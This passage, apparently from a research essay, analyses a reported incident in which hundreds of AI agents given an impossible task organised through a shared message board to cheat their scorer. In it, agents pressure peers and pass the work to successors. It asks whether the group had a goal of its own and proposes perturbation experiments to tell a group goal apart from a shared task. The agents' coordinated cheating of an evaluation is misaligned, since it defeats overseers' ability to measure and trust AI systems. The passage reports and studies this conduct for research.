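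The best evidence that the group had a goal of its own is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for what they called the collective. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this. However, many of these agents had little left to lose, because they expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway or had nearly used up their budgets. Other agents also pressured them to volunteer. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and one researcher said that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. Individual agents can be willing to help each other without the group having a goal of its own.

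The records include two accidental disturbances. The agent that started the main message board handed its work to a successor, and the project continued. This is a kind of persistence, but the successor had the same task, so it had the same reason to continue. Later, many agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, and the attack declined sharply. A group with a strong goal of its own might have replaced its coordinators and carried on. But METR also attributes the decline to a lack of useful results, and too many agents stopped at once for this to be a fair test.

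Researchers can read what agents write to each other, which they cannot do with cells. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) considers this an important advantage of studying groups of language models. In this case, there was so much text that METR had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents. Those agents made mistakes, so some details may be wrong.

On present evidence, the better explanation of the incident is that very similar agents shared one task. Even so, a test of one agent with an impossible task might have revealed that it would try to cheat, but not that hundreds would organise themselves to do it.

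### Disturbing the assembled system

Experiments on embryos suggest a more direct test: disturbing the assembled system and seeing which outcome it restores. The experimenter has to separate the possible goals, as with the plankton that might have been following either light or oxygen.

Riedl's game would be a good place to start. Suppose ten agents have settled on a total of 400, and the experimenter secretly adds 30 to one agent's guess in every round. If the others lower their guesses by a combined 30, the group corrects errors, but it has restored only the total that every agent was told to reach. The experimenter could then replace the agent that guesses highest with one that guesses low in other groups. Many sets of ten numbers add up to 400, so the task does not require the old division of roles. If groups repeatedly returned to it even when another division would have been easier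 to reach, they would be restoring something that nobody had asked for.

A similar test could distinguish a shared task from a group goal in a sealed simulation of something like the July incident. Once a joint project is under way, the experimenter tells every agent that it has already passed its task. If the project was only a means of passing, the agents should stop working on it. They might not believe the message, so the experimenter should also give it to agents working alone. If those agents stop, but the group carries on, replaces any coordinators the experimenter removes, and finds a new route when the old one is blocked, then the group would be pursuing something that tests of single agents had missed.
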